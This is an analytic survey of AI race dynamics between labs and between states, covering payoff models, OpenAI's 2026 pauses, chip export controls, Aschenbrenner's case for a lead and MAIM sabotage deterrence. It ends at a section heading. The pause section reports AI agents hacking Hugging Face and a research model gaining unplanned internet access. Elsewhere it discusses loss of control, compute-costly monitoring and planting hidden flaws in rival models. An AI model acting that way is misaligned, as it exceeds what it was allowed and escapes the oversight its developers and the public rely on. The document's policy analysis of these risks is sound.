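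*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a worse disaster may not stop rivals from racing, because the disaster would hit winners and losers alike. Suppose two developers are racing, and whichever wins has a 20% chance of destroying everything. A developer that drops out still faces the 20% risk from its rival and also loses the prize. Making the disaster ten times worse makes racing and dropping out worse by the same amount. The argument is weaker if the developer that drops out is the more dangerous one, or if dropping out persuades the other to slow down.

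Experiments suggest that people take the most risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This differs from the 2013 model with public information, in which a runner-up who is far behind accepts second place, so the leader can be careful. But the game's setback affected only a winner who had chosen unsafe development, so players had less reason to be cautious than if they had been risking everyone's lives. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI models played an extended version of the game and followed more extreme strategies than people did.

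### The security dilemma between states

States can end up in a race even if none of them wants to dominate the others. When one state acts to protect itself, others feel less safe and respond in kind, a pattern that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. Suppose the United States builds a guarded data centre to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid. China cannot tell whether the system is also looking for flaws in Chinese software, so it builds one too, and the United States takes this as proof that it was right to build the first.

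Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American military might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology if the only alternative seemed to be falling behind.

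People who favour racing often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race. The situation may instead be a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too.

Which of the two applies depends largely on how much the winner gains over the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a model of two states in which a state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that pauses is completely safe, and one that races is 85% safe. To work an example, let a disaster be worth 0, and suppose that two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning, which rises to 73% for a state that races while the other pauses. One state's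 expected payoffs are then:

| What the two states do | W = 0.3 | W = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Both race | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.70 | 0.39 |

When W is 0.3, a state should pause if it expects its rival to pause (0.85 against 0.81) and race if it expects its rival to race (0.72 against 0.70). Inspections that reassured both sides might be enough. With these numbers, once W rises above about 0.47, racing is better whatever the rival does. When W is 0.8, therefore, reassurance is not enough, and the states would have to penalise racing or share the prize.

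Bostrom's warning gives governments a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to race. The more firmly they believe him about what the winner would gain, the higher they will estimate W, and the harder it will be to persuade them to hold back. Tomasik worried about this in 2013, after a friend suggested that publicising the idea of an AI arms race might start one. He decided that the idea was already too well known to contain, and that governments would be less likely to panic if they thought about it early.

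### Commercial pressure on firms

Firms are less likely than states to see a rival's success as a catastrophe. An investor who owns shares in both Alphabet and Microsoft may not care much which of them wins. But managers and founders usually have most of their wealth and reputation tied to one company, and they need money and talented staff long before anyone builds superintelligence. A laboratory whose model is six months out of date may lose customers, and then have trouble paying for the chips to train the next one.

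*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which all the companies spend less on safety than they would like and none gains an advantage. Anthropic illustrates how hard this is to avoid. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety founded it, yet Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) likewise blames their split for a race towards ever more powerful models.

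Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much commercial rivalry speeds up AI development. He modelled three laboratories during a takeoff that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In his model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if all three are bound by a rule that serves their joint interests. The rule also lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

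Each laboratory in the model bears only a third of the losses a catastrophe would cause the three of them, so it has too little reason to slow down. But Gan calculated that this does not fully explain their speed. At racing pace, an extra month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.083. A laboratory that ignored its rivals' losses and hurried only out of impatience would accept that delay for a reduction of just 0.0075, so competition for the commercial prize must explain the rest of the speed.

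These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed, so the model can't be evidence that real laboratories are racing. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. If that risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed speed.

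Gan finds that if one laboratory alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost. Gan also finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Bostrom feared that openness would instead speed up the race. The two disagree because Gan assumes perfect and immediate openness, so that even a reckless laboratory gains nothing by hurrying. Gan accepts that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

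### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

In the terms of the 2013 model, this promise removes one team from the race and lowers its enmity towards the leader to almost nothing. With only two teams, the other would have no rival left and could be completely safe. OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to weaken the motive for taking dangerous risks.

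A serious weakness of the promise is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is safe and well-intentioned enough to deserve its help. People who have spent years competing with a company are unlikely to judge its values impartially. The promise also depends on one company being clearly ahead. When several are close, as in late 2026, each can reasonably think it might finish first. If Sentinel is right to expect superhuman AI around 2028, the trigger's two-year horizon no longer looks remote, yet OpenAI is still competing with Anthropic and Google.

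OpenAI's other commitments have become looser. The company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The charter was still online in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) did not repeat the clause. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote only that he expected periods when the company would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could do this without giving up its place in the race.

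### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI then slowed down on its own, which the 2013 model does not predict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

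OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that this time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that it acknowledged a competitive disadvantage from doing so.

The pauses are evidence that safety can benefit a company as well as slow it down. A company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits, angry customers and resignations, whoever wins the race. OpenAI's structure may also have helped. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

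But the pauses were also small sacrifices compared with what stopping a race would require. They lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI went on with other work during the first. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Astra was so popular that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. A developer with a two-month lead could pause for four weeks and still be ahead. The 2013 model allows for this, since a developer far enough ahead can take more safety precautions. A pause long enough to give a rival the lead would be much stronger evidence against the model.

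Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the pause. It said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, and by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for slower development across the industry. Still, OpenAI's pause did not start a general slowdown, which is broadly consistent with Gan's model.

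OpenAI's leaders seem to have drawn the same conclusion. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped the whole industry would slow down, even as the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Siddiqui adds that Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. If the race works as it does in the models, a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep racing as long as its rivals do.

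However, agreeing to slow down may be illegal. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to hold back AI in breach of American competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Competition law deliberately keeps companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma because customers usually benefit when rivals cannot agree to hold back, and it has no obvious exception for products that might kill people.

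Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety audits on 29 September. Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed something closer to a common rule, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached an agreed capability threshold. To help measure progress, OpenAI decided to publish how well its successive models predict text. OpenAI has not yet specified where the first threshold should be, or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

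## The view that one side should stay ahead

If restraint by one developer only lets its rivals catch up, a country might reasonably prefer to be so far ahead that it has time to be careful. People who hold this view think that someone will build superintelligence whatever governments agree, and they want a democracy to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the case at length in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024.

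### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than ten years. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a much smaller technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced, such as guided bombs and tank sights that worked in dust storms. In a ground war of 100 hours, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Nuclear weapons might not protect the side that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

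He argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States could not count on such a lead, because China could catch up by building more and stealing what it lacked. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. He estimated that at least half of AI progress came from better algorithms, and thought a spy could pass on the essentials in an hour's phone call, while a thief who took a finished model would not need to train one.

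Aschenbrenner's main reason for fearing an authoritarian winner was that robot police and AI surveillance might keep it in power forever. He didn't know which values are right, so he wanted a world in which people can still find out that they were wrong. He said his objection was not simply that American values are better.

Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would restrain only the governments that kept it. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so either would have gained very little by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had gone down to zero, a side that secretly built a few hundred could have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thought an agreement on superintelligence would be like disarming to zero, because a secret project only months ahead could gain a decisive advantage. Any government that took the technology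 seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

On this view, safety comes from the lead itself. Aschenbrenner thought a country two years ahead could delay six months for safety during a takeoff, while one only two months ahead would have no margin. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues supports him on this point, since when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader takes more precautions the larger its lead is.

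But a country that uses most of a two-year lead to work on safety no longer has the overwhelming superiority that was supposed to keep authoritarian rivals in check. Its generals may object to giving that up.

### From an essay to official language

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret with government money. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) noted the following month that most of Washington still had the less specific goal of keeping a general technological lead over China.

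Official statements since then have mostly been less specific, though they describe AI as a race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, meaning a race for dominance in AI as a whole. Vice President JD Vance came closer to Aschenbrenner's argument in a May 2025 interview. Asked about pausing AI, he wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that if it did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. In November 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed new chip restrictions as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race" and called China "our foremost enemy", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

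A government can lengthen its lead by speeding up its own laboratories or by slowing its rival down. The first gives its laboratories less time for safety testing, while the second may give them more.

### American chip controls

Export controls are the main American tool for slowing China's AI development. They target advanced chips because training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, and most are designed by the American company Nvidia. A laboratory with a tenth of the chips needs either ten times as long or much better algorithms to train the same model.

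The United States has been tightening these controls since October 2022, with some reversals. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within the limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. It then permitted licensed sales of the much more powerful H200. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that these chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The government thus gave up some of the lead in exchange for revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States, and Chinese laboratories that buy from Nvidia do buy less from its Chinese competitors. Opponents of the sales wanted to deny Chinese laboratories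 computing power.

Few H200s reached China at first, partly because Beijing was also restricting them. An American official told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the internet company Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, after $2.4 billion of sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

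The day before, the US Commerce Department had restricted a way around the controls. Chinese companies that could not import chips could rent them in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units on a scale of processing performance. An H200 rates just under 16,000 on that scale, so the limit is about 760 H200s, less than a tenth of what ByteDance received in the summer.

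Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres linked to share work count as one, so a company can't get round the limit by spreading its chips across connected buildings. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It does not apply to systems that recommend products or videos. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets the reporting conditions.

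The official aim is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons design, cyber-espionage and "algorithmic theft" among the reasons. It uses "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI in general.

Chip controls don't prevent the theft of algorithms, which Aschenbrenner thought were at least as important. The November rule also removed an export control category for the trained parameters of AI models. The Biden administration had created that category in January 2025 as part of a wider set of controls that the government never enforced, so removing it probably made little practical difference.

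Smuggling looks like a bigger problem than legal sales. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is 750,000 to a million chips, compared with the roughly 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received legally by August. Officials already suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but he was back in charge by 4 December. If the estimate is roughly right, enforcing the existing rules might extend the American lead more than writing new ones.

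The controls may also shorten the lead in the long run by creating customers for Chinese chipmakers. Chinese experts make this prediction in the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in Washington believing the prediction, but Beijing's own limits on the H200 also support it. A government that restricts chips its companies want to buy presumably thinks a domestic industry is worth some delay. Washington has restricted the trade to stay ahead now, while Beijing has done so to catch up later. The American approach looks better if superintelligence arrives around 2028, but the Chinese one might look better if it takes until 2040.

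### China's draft controls

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

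China doesn't have an overall lead, so these controls can't preserve one. They could keep American companies from copying particular Chinese methods, such as ways of training good models on fewer chips. They would matter much more if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. They could also hinder Chinese companies that sell abroad. The exemption for published work limits the controls' effect for now, since anyone can download China's best-known models.

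### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman object to a race for superintelligence. They grant its supporters the two assumptions that make racing look rational, then examine what else follows from them.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a narrower idea than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Its capabilities would have to grow very quickly, because otherwise other states would keep up or intervene. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities. The second assumption is that governments understand this advantage and care above all about their own survival, since otherwise there would be no rival to race against.

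Now consider an American project from Beijing. If it succeeds, China's nuclear weapons stop protecting China. A government that puts survival first might then attack the project while it still can, with a cyberattack or conventional missiles on data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stays small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up fighting. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

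- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. But then the United States has no reason to race.
- The United States hides its progress. But a project this size needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China thinks it can still win. But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Espionage makes the choice worse. If China can steal the work, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

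Even if the project survives, a system powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would make losing control both worse and more likely. It could defeat its maker's army as well as every other, and if it became that powerful within a few months, engineers would have very little time to adapt their controls. If the engineers did keep control, the few officials or managers in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, which would undermine the aim of defending democracy.

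Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so inspections would not need to be close to perfect.

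That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a state that races alone. Someone who thinks the United States would probably win safely and then prosper might set it at 12 instead, which would make racing the better choice whatever China did. Katzke and Futerman keep the figure low because they think a lone racer still risks war, loss of control and damage to its own institutions. They write that even a non-negligible chance of these would make both states prefer mutual restraint. This seems too strong, since governments often accept non-negligible risks when the prize is large.

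Another of their examples is more persuasive because it shows why a frightened government might race. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they regard a Chinese superintelligence as being as disastrous as losing control of their own, racing looks half as dangerous as holding back. An inspection system that cut the 20% to 5% would make holding back the safer choice. Adding the risk of war would strengthen the case for restraint.

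### A leader with a large margin

Aschenbrenner's reply to much of this is that a leader two years ahead is not in the desperate race that Katzke and Futerman describe. It has time to test its system, and Congress and the courts have time to decide who may give that system orders. To reduce the danger of war, *Situational Awareness* proposes a deal. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. China would agree because it could no longer win. Aschenbrenner's precedent was the bargain over nuclear weapons, in which states that gave up the bomb received help with nuclear power.

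The problem with this offer is its timing. A rival that has just realised it will lose has the most reason to attack, and, as with Bostrom's common good principle, nothing would hold the winner to its promise. An offer made earlier, while China could still do serious damage, would be more believable. But an early offer to a rival that could still win is very close to the kind of treaty Aschenbrenner called fanciful.

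So a large lead protects fairly well against accidents, helps somewhat against abuse of power at home, and may make war more likely. The best version of the policy would probably be to widen the lead by slowing China down, use the extra time for safety work, and start negotiating well before victory is certain. Katzke and Futerman could accept part of this, since they distinguish racing to superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage. The policy would still require a large lead, and as of December 2026 the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

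### Whether China is racing

This view assumes that China wants to build superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputed that in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that Americans had promoted the idea of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part, and that acting on this idea could start a real race.

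The American side has been quick to assume a race. *Situational Awareness* itself predicts that China will compete "if and when" its leaders wake up to AGI, and Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know their intentions. Some of the people making the argument also stood to gain from it. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. That is a reason to look for evidence from China, though it doesn't make him wrong.

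Chinese official plans fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's view reasonably well. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council issued in August 2025 promotes AI use in factories, hospitals and government offices, and its headline targets are for how widely people adopt it. Beijing's handling of the H200 also looks odd for a government that thinks the next two years will be decisive, since such a government would take every chip it could get. Chinese laboratories also give away models that a state seeking sole control would presumably keep.

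There is evidence on the other side too. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI, for superintelligence. The smuggled chips suggest that somebody in China badly wants more computing power, and the October draft treats some models and agents as technology worth guarding. None of this shows what the government intends. Companies everywhere announce grand goals, and ByteDance could use a million chips just to serve its customers. But before 2023, an observer of the United States would also have seen only companies racing to superintelligence, not the government. The Chinese government could also change course before its published plans do, and would have good reason to keep that quiet.

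Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right that there is little evidence of a Chinese state race to superintelligence, though the evidence of a contest over chips and AI in general is much stronger. The clearest sign that such a race had begun would be Beijing taking chips from companies such as ByteDance and Tencent and pooling them in one project. American policy could help bring that about. Nanos and colleagues responded to the latest restrictions by declaring in *No Red Flags* that "The Intelligence War has begun", and Chinese officials can read that too.

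## The view that rivals should deter each other from pulling ahead

A state that is behind in the race to superintelligence can try to catch up, or it can sabotage the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed a system of deterrence based on such sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and a few months later went to Meta to run its new superintelligence division. The paper called the system mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded, and so would not try.

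### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat would arise whether or not anyone planned it. A rival that built a superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so other states have a motive to stop the project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that these states also have the means. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

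They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs design their own successors with no people doing the research. This is close to Bostrom's crossover, after which a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what a project was doing. If it looked dangerous, hackers might secretly spoil its training runs, and later attack its computers openly. If the project continued, the rival might strike the data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To make accidents less likely, states would tell each other what they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and gradually replace spying with inspections.

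Deterrence between governments doesn't stop a terrorist who has a copy of a model that can design a virus. The paper therefore also asks governments to keep track of advanced chips, protect trained models from theft, and make developers block dangerous uses. The protection against theft is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because China can't watch or sabotage a laboratory that its intelligence services can't get into. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should stop short of the very best cybersecurity. That would leave models open to theft by states, which is what Aschenbrenner most wanted to prevent. A defender of MAIM could answer that theft is a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

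### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's cities | To disable the rival's AI project, and do worse if that fails |
| When it has to act | After the other side attacks | Before the other side's project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar pick up a missile launch within minutes | Spies have to judge how far research has got |
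| What hardening and dispersal do | Protect the weapons needed for retaliation, so neither side has to hurry | Protect the project from sabotage, so a rival may want to strike early |

Timing matters most, because a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose the ability to act. During the Cold War each side could safely wait, since its submarines could retaliate even after a devastating attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies on first strikes to enforce the rules, whereas peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

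Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them (an obvious red line, a visible attack, a known attacker and a shared understanding of the rules) and doubt that it has the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which doesn't depend on retaliation. They add that a victim doesn't have to know who attacked it, since a laboratory that expects its training runs to be sabotaged has less reason to start them. MAIM also only has to last for some years, they argue, until states can set up something more stable. The comparison with Iran shows that sabotage can be a policy, but Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

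### Where the line would be

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, comes too late to serve as the trigger because a rival would have almost no time left to respond. The recursion may also happen gradually. A laboratory could let AI do 40% of its research one year and 60% the next, and no single increase would seem to justify a war. A trigger based on a dangerous skill would be hard to set because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and can make it considerably more capable after training.

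Even METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to make the same estimate.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say that the line that triggers a response doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian drones: no one knows exactly what a drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if it knew that no NATO country would shoot.

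In both examples, though, the side that crosses the line knows it is doing something hostile. A company that hands more of its programming to AI probably thinks it is just doing business. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the company would learn otherwise from small, early acts of sabotage. That may be true, but then states would have to carry out some attacks to make the threat understood.

Rivals would also have to choose the right targets for sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is trying to pull ahead, and order sabotage, although the chips are for a national cloud service. Officials could also make the opposite mistake, tracking chips but missing an advance that comes from a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek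 surprised officials from the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a strong model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

Even a well-aimed attack may only slow a project down, because developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games he had taken part in by April 2025, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a simple game. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but if the two states play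 only once, they end up sabotaging each other. Constant low-level sabotage is not the outcome Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted, in which the threat alone deters rivals.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubted that larger attacks were feasible. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also noted that a state gains little by giving in, because it loses its project whether it stops for fear of sabotage or carries on and the sabotage works.

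An example with invented numbers shows how likely sabotage must be to work for the threat of it to deter a state. Suppose a state values a successful superintelligence at 100 and stopping at 0, and loses 10 in wasted investment if a rival wrecks its project. It should go ahead unless it thinks the sabotage has at least a 91% chance of working. If the rival also threatened punishment that raised the loss from 10 to 100, a 50% chance would be enough to stop it. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that if sabotage can only delay a project, a rival has to threaten to hurt the country in other ways, which is much more dangerous.

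But sabotage can do harm without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or just claim that it had. American commanders would then hesitate to trust the model with weapons, and a superintelligence gives much less of an advantage if its owner dares not use it militarily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a project under threat has to spend money and time on defence, and that a state willing to do this while refusing all inspection reveals its intentions to its rivals, which on this view makes MAIM useful even when it fails to deter.

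### Escalation and secrecy

Sabotage could also lead to the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its data centres, and deterrence would then allow the race to continue.

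Mazarr and his colleagues worried most about the long wait before any attack, when each government would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough that nobody knows how to recognise. Mazarr's group feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In Arnold's version, each side expects the other to attack if it thinks its rival is close to a breakthrough, so each feels pressure to attack first.

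A laboratory that expects sabotage has reason to hide its best results, spread its work over many sites and falsely claim to be behind. Arnold also points out that a spy who can tell how advanced a model is can probably steal the methods behind it, so each side would treat the other's monitoring as theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, which would lead governments to spy on and threaten each other with or without a doctrine. They would rather have states agree on a ladder of responses than improvise in a panic. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful race, but it is less convincing against Mazarr, who wants governments to promise publicly not to attack each other's AI projects. Although such a promise might not hold in a crisis, it would not lead officials to regard an attack on a data centre as normal.

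### When a state would start a preventive war

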